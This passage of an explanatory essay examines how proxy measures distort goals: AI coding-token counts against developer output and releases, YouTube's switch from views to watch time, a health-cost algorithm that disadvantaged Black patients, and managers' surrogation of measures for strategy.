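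The developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Before they had AI, early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues. Anyone ranking developers by tokens would have attributed that difference to the tools. He and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing developers with their own past, but they cannot rule out that some people became more motivated in the same month that they adopted AI.

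The study gives some support to defenders of usage counts. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and kept growing as the developer used it more. But more productive developers also accumulate more use, so He and colleagues treat the later growth as an association. Spending grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the cost of Claude Code tokens rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

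### How far the goal distorted the work

These developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a published goal gives people a reason to do so. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and very small ones became less common. Developers could have started splitting their work as soon as the company announced the goal, but output barely changed then. It rose when each developer adopted AI. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

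This makes the case a partial exception to Strathern's version of Goodhart's law. One likely reason is that another person or program usually had to check a pull request before it could count, while tokens are counted without any check.

However, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the total number of pull requests also tripled, the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Human reviewers left a written comment on 21 per cent of pull requests, down from 39 per cent.

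Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality when reviewers have become less thorough, because it depends on their standards. Reversals are better evidence, but they don't reveal unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to change later.

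Bug fixes also grew faster than other work. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use had multiplied bug fixes by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The company's records don't distinguish between the two, and they show the same goal as met in either case.

### From written code to released software

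Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They used past developers for comparison because many current ones use AI privately without leaving a record.

The estimated effect depends on how close the measure is to a finished product. For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion of code to agents that work alone, the results were:

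| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

An employer who counted lines of code would report a seventeenfold gain, and one who counted releases would report 30 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. People still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release, so extra code helps little if a team lacks time for those jobs. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below 1 means each is of limited use without more of the other.

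A simplified calculation with one stage of production shows how strong that limit is. Let *x* be the amount of code and *h* the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, finished output is

(½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26 per cent, and any amount of code beyond that adds less than one percentage point. In this example, an employer would gain more by giving reviewers extra time than by ordering more code.

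The study has no random assignment either. People often adopt a tool when they start a demanding project, so their activity might have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption, ran the same analysis on programming tools without AI, and compared one of their estimates with earlier randomised experiments. These checks make it likely that AI caused a large part of the increase. The evidence is weaker for private company software, because most of the data come from public projects.

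### Whether downloads are a fair test

Demirer and colleagues looked at four software marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's store and in Google's store for browser extensions. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or number of ratings, had not risen in any of the four.

This comparison is much weaker than the one between developers because it only tracks whole markets over time, so it cannot show what use would have been without AI. Still, the flat totals are hard to reconcile with a rush of new apps that many people wanted.

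Downloads would be an unfair measure of programmers' productivity. People have limited time for apps, so a better app may mostly take users from another. An improvement to an existing app does not count as a new app. Software that a company writes for its own staff never reaches a store, yet a tool that saves each of a dozen specialists a day a week might be worth more than a game with a million downloads.

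Downloads are a fairer test of whether the public has gained from the additional apps, but people could switch to apps that suit them better without total use rising. Demirer and colleagues found little evidence of this, because a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. They could not tell whether those apps were poor or hard to find. A survey of people who had tried them would help to answer that.

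### YouTube's change from views to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click on. A click counted as a view even if the person left within seconds, so uploaders could gain from misleading titles and thumbnails. That year, YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching, which made watch time, another usage count, the target.

Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20 per cent when the company changed its recommendations to favour viewing time over views. The change had failed by the old measure, but the company kept it because it considered viewing time a better sign of what people valued. It set a goal of a billion hours a day, which it reached in 2016.

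When YouTube measured watch time, a misleading title no longer helped a video if viewers left at once. But the measure favoured longer videos and included hours that viewers regretted. YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watch time". Because most viewers never give ratings, it trains a model to predict them.

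The growth in hours doesn't show that the change made viewers better off, or even that the change caused most of the growth. Smartphones spread and YouTube gained users in the same years. Many uploaders made longer videos, but they had a second reason to, because for much of that period YouTube allowed mid-video advertisements only in videos of at least ten minutes. Outsiders can't separate these causes because no group of viewers kept the old system throughout.

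### Health costs as a measure of health need

A proxy can do harm even when nobody is trying to raise its value. A clear case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

The hospital in the study wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health costs, because cost data are easy to obtain and sicker people usually cost more to treat. Cost was therefore the label, the machine learning term for the outcome a model learns to predict, and it stood in for the actual target, need.

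When access to care is unequal, medical costs don't reliably reflect the need for care, because people who have trouble reaching a doctor, or who distrust doctors, receive less treatment. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of its predictions would not have revealed the problem.

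The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients who scored in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. In a simulation that gave places to sicker Black patients ahead of healthier white ones until the gap closed, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

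The researchers also trained new models on the same patients' data, changing only the label:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

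The first and third models are each best at finding what they were trained to predict. The Black share of the selected group is almost twice as high under one as under the other, although neither uses race as an input. This is stronger evidence than a company's ordinary records can provide, because the researchers had cost and health data for the same people and could change the label while keeping the rest fixed.

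Counts of chronic conditions are still a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records, so the new label would also miss some illness where access to care is poor. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar. At the same risk score, Black patients were again in worse health. The sickest patients also aren't necessarily the ones extra care would help most. A hospital could learn which patients benefit most only by testing the programme.

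The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. In 2019 New York's regulators wrote to the parent company, UnitedHealth, about the findings. A federal rule issued in 2024 requires health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such tools.

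### Managers who mistake the measure for the goal

Unlike the hospital algorithm, which could only optimise the label it had, managers know that a measure stands for something else, but they can lose sight of this. Accounting researchers call this mistake surrogation. For example, a manager who has to improve customer satisfaction may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction.

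Surrogation differs from cheating. An engineer who runs pointless tasks to climb a ranking knows the tasks are pointless. A manager who sincerely concludes from that ranking that the engineer is productive is engaging in surrogation. Removing the reward can discourage the engineer but may not change the manager's mind.

In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler gave participants acting as managers a strategy and measures of it, then tested whether they would make choices that raised a measure at the strategy's expense. Participants did so more when their pay depended on the measure. Some of the tendency remained after the researchers removed the incentive, and even when raising the measure cost participants money, so a desire for money does not fully explain it. Paying participants on several measures of the same strategy reduced the increase caused by incentives.

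In later experiments, Black, Meservy and colleagues (2021) showed that people can begin to treat a measure as the goal simply because they receive it, even when they know it matters no more to their pay than other measures. If the same happens in offices, a ranking by token use could influence managers' judgement even where performance reviews officially ignore it.

To explain why incentives make the problem worse, Bentley (2019) proposed that people first change their decisions to raise the measure they are paid for, then adjust their beliefs to fit and overestimate how much the measure affects the real outcome. When Bentley let participants explain their decisions in writing, they distorted their decisions less and were less prone to surrogation. In a further experiment, Choi and colleagues found that people who helped choose a strategy were also less likely to confuse it with its measure,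 but taking part in the discussion without choosing did not seem to help.

These experiments can separate the effects of incentives from those of habit or ability, because the researchers decided who received which incentive. But the decisions were simplified, and participants' careers and relationships with colleagues were not at stake. The experiments are good evidence that surrogation happens, but weaker evidence about how much damage it does in companies.

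Cases from real companies are more dramatic but harder to interpret. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked how many products each one held. Under pressure to sell more, employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. Harris and Tayler, in *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (2019), attribute the scandal to surrogation by the bank's management. But employees could have opened many of the same accounts out of fear of dismissal or dishonesty, and no one can tell from the bank's records what its managers believed.

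Some executives encourage surrogation on purpose. In interviews with 27 managers, Reinking, Arnold and Sutton found that senior executives designed dashboards so that the managers below them would pursue the measures shown as if they were the strategy. The managers thought such dashboards improved performance. Treating a measure as the strategy may save time where the measure is good and the job is narrow, but people who do so find it hard to notice when the two diverge.
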